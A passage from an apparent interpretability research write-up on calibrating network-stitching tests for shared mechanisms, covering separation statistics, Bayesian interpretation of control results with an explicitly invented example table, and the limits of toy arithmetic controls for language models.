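where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in each group. On the families of image models described earlier, an unrestricted linear map scored 2.02 and a rotation 3.03. Those families were only assumed to differ, but the same formula works for groups with a known difference.

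The following numbers are invented. In both cases, pairs with the same mechanism recover 95% on average, with a standard deviation of 3 points.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean recovery, same mechanism | 95% | 95% |
| Mean recovery, different mechanisms | 93% | 40% |
| Standard deviation, different mechanisms | 3 points | 10 points |
| Separation $d'$ | 0.7 | 7.5 |
| Same-mechanism pairs above 90% | 95% | 95% |
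| Different-mechanism pairs above 90% | 84% | almost none |

Suppose a researcher stitches a small network with a known mechanism into a large network that nobody has analysed, and recovery is above 90%. Before the test, the researcher thought the large network was equally likely to share the mechanism or have the other one. In case 1, the result raises the probability that it shares the mechanism only from 50% to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.84), or 53%, because recovery this high is almost as likely when the mechanisms differ (84%) as when they match (95%).

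In case 2, the result is strong evidence, but the number of control pairs limits how strong. If none of 20 independent different-mechanism pairs scored above 90%, the true rate could still be as high as about 14% (at that rate, all 20 would score 90% or below about 5% of the time). With the cautious figure of 14%, the probability rises to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.14), or 87%. Pairs that share a network are not independent, so five small networks and five large ones give fewer than 25 independent tests.

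The calculation also assumes that the large network uses either X or Y. If it uses some third mechanism, the control gives no direct evidence of how well the stitch would work, and researchers can rarely list all the possible mechanisms.

A brief literature search found no study that has calibrated stitching in this way on networks of unequal width. *What the Primary Lund Plane Omits*, an example of current practice at equal width, stitched two jet classifiers of width 128 in both directions with five random seeds, and included the self-stitches described earlier. These controls show how much performance a stitch loses between identical networks, but not how much it would keep between networks known to work differently.

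The closest study is by Grant, who applied Model Alignment Search to copies of a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, some fine-tuned to be toxic and others to be non-toxic. Toxic models matched each other better than they matched non-toxic ones. But non-toxic models matched toxic ones about as well as they matched each other, so only the toxic models' matches distinguished the two groups. All the copies had the same width, and their difference in behaviour may not reflect a difference in mechanism.

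### From toy tasks to language models

Small arithmetic networks make good controls because researchers can check almost everything about them, but a threshold found on them may not apply to a large language model. Modular addition has only 59 possible answers, so an affine stitch from a sender of width 128 can place every cluster centre freely. It cannot do this for the tokens of ordinary text, so a stitch that fails to separate mechanisms in the toy task might do better on text. But if a language model has a width of several thousand and the task has only two answers, the stitch has even more freedom than in the toy task. A good result on the toy task could then overstate how well the stitch separates mechanisms in the language model.

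A language model also carries out many computations in the same residual stream, so a stitch that replaces the whole activation may get the right answer through a mechanism other than the one under study. Even in the small networks, Zhong and colleagues found several imperfect copies of the pizza algorithm running in parallel, and possible hybrids of pizza and clock.

Toy controls are still useful for comparing methods. If one training objective or family of stitches distinguishes torus networks from disc networks at two widths and another does not, that is a reason to try the first on language models. Toy controls can also reveal problems that nobody would notice in a larger network, such as the frequency mismatch.

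It would be better to set the threshold with controls built from the language models under study, because the stitches would then have the same widths, layers and tokenizer as the real comparison. For example, a researcher could fine-tune several copies of Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m to choose between "is" and "are". Some copies would train on sentences where only the grammar indicates the answer, and others on sentences where only a marker token does. Testing each copy on sentences where the two cues conflict would confirm which one it uses.

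Fine-tuning may change mainly the later layers, so the "different" copies in such a control may still represent the sentence in nearly the same way at a middle layer. A stitch there would correctly succeed, because the two mechanisms have not yet diverged. The researcher would first have to find the layer where they diverge. Klabunde and colleagues suggest checking earlier layers by training a simple classifier on the activations and seeing whether it makes the same pattern of errors as the full model. If classifiers trained on the marker copies' activations already follow the marker at the layer of the stitch, and those trained on the grammar copies' activations do not, the pair is a fair control at that layer.
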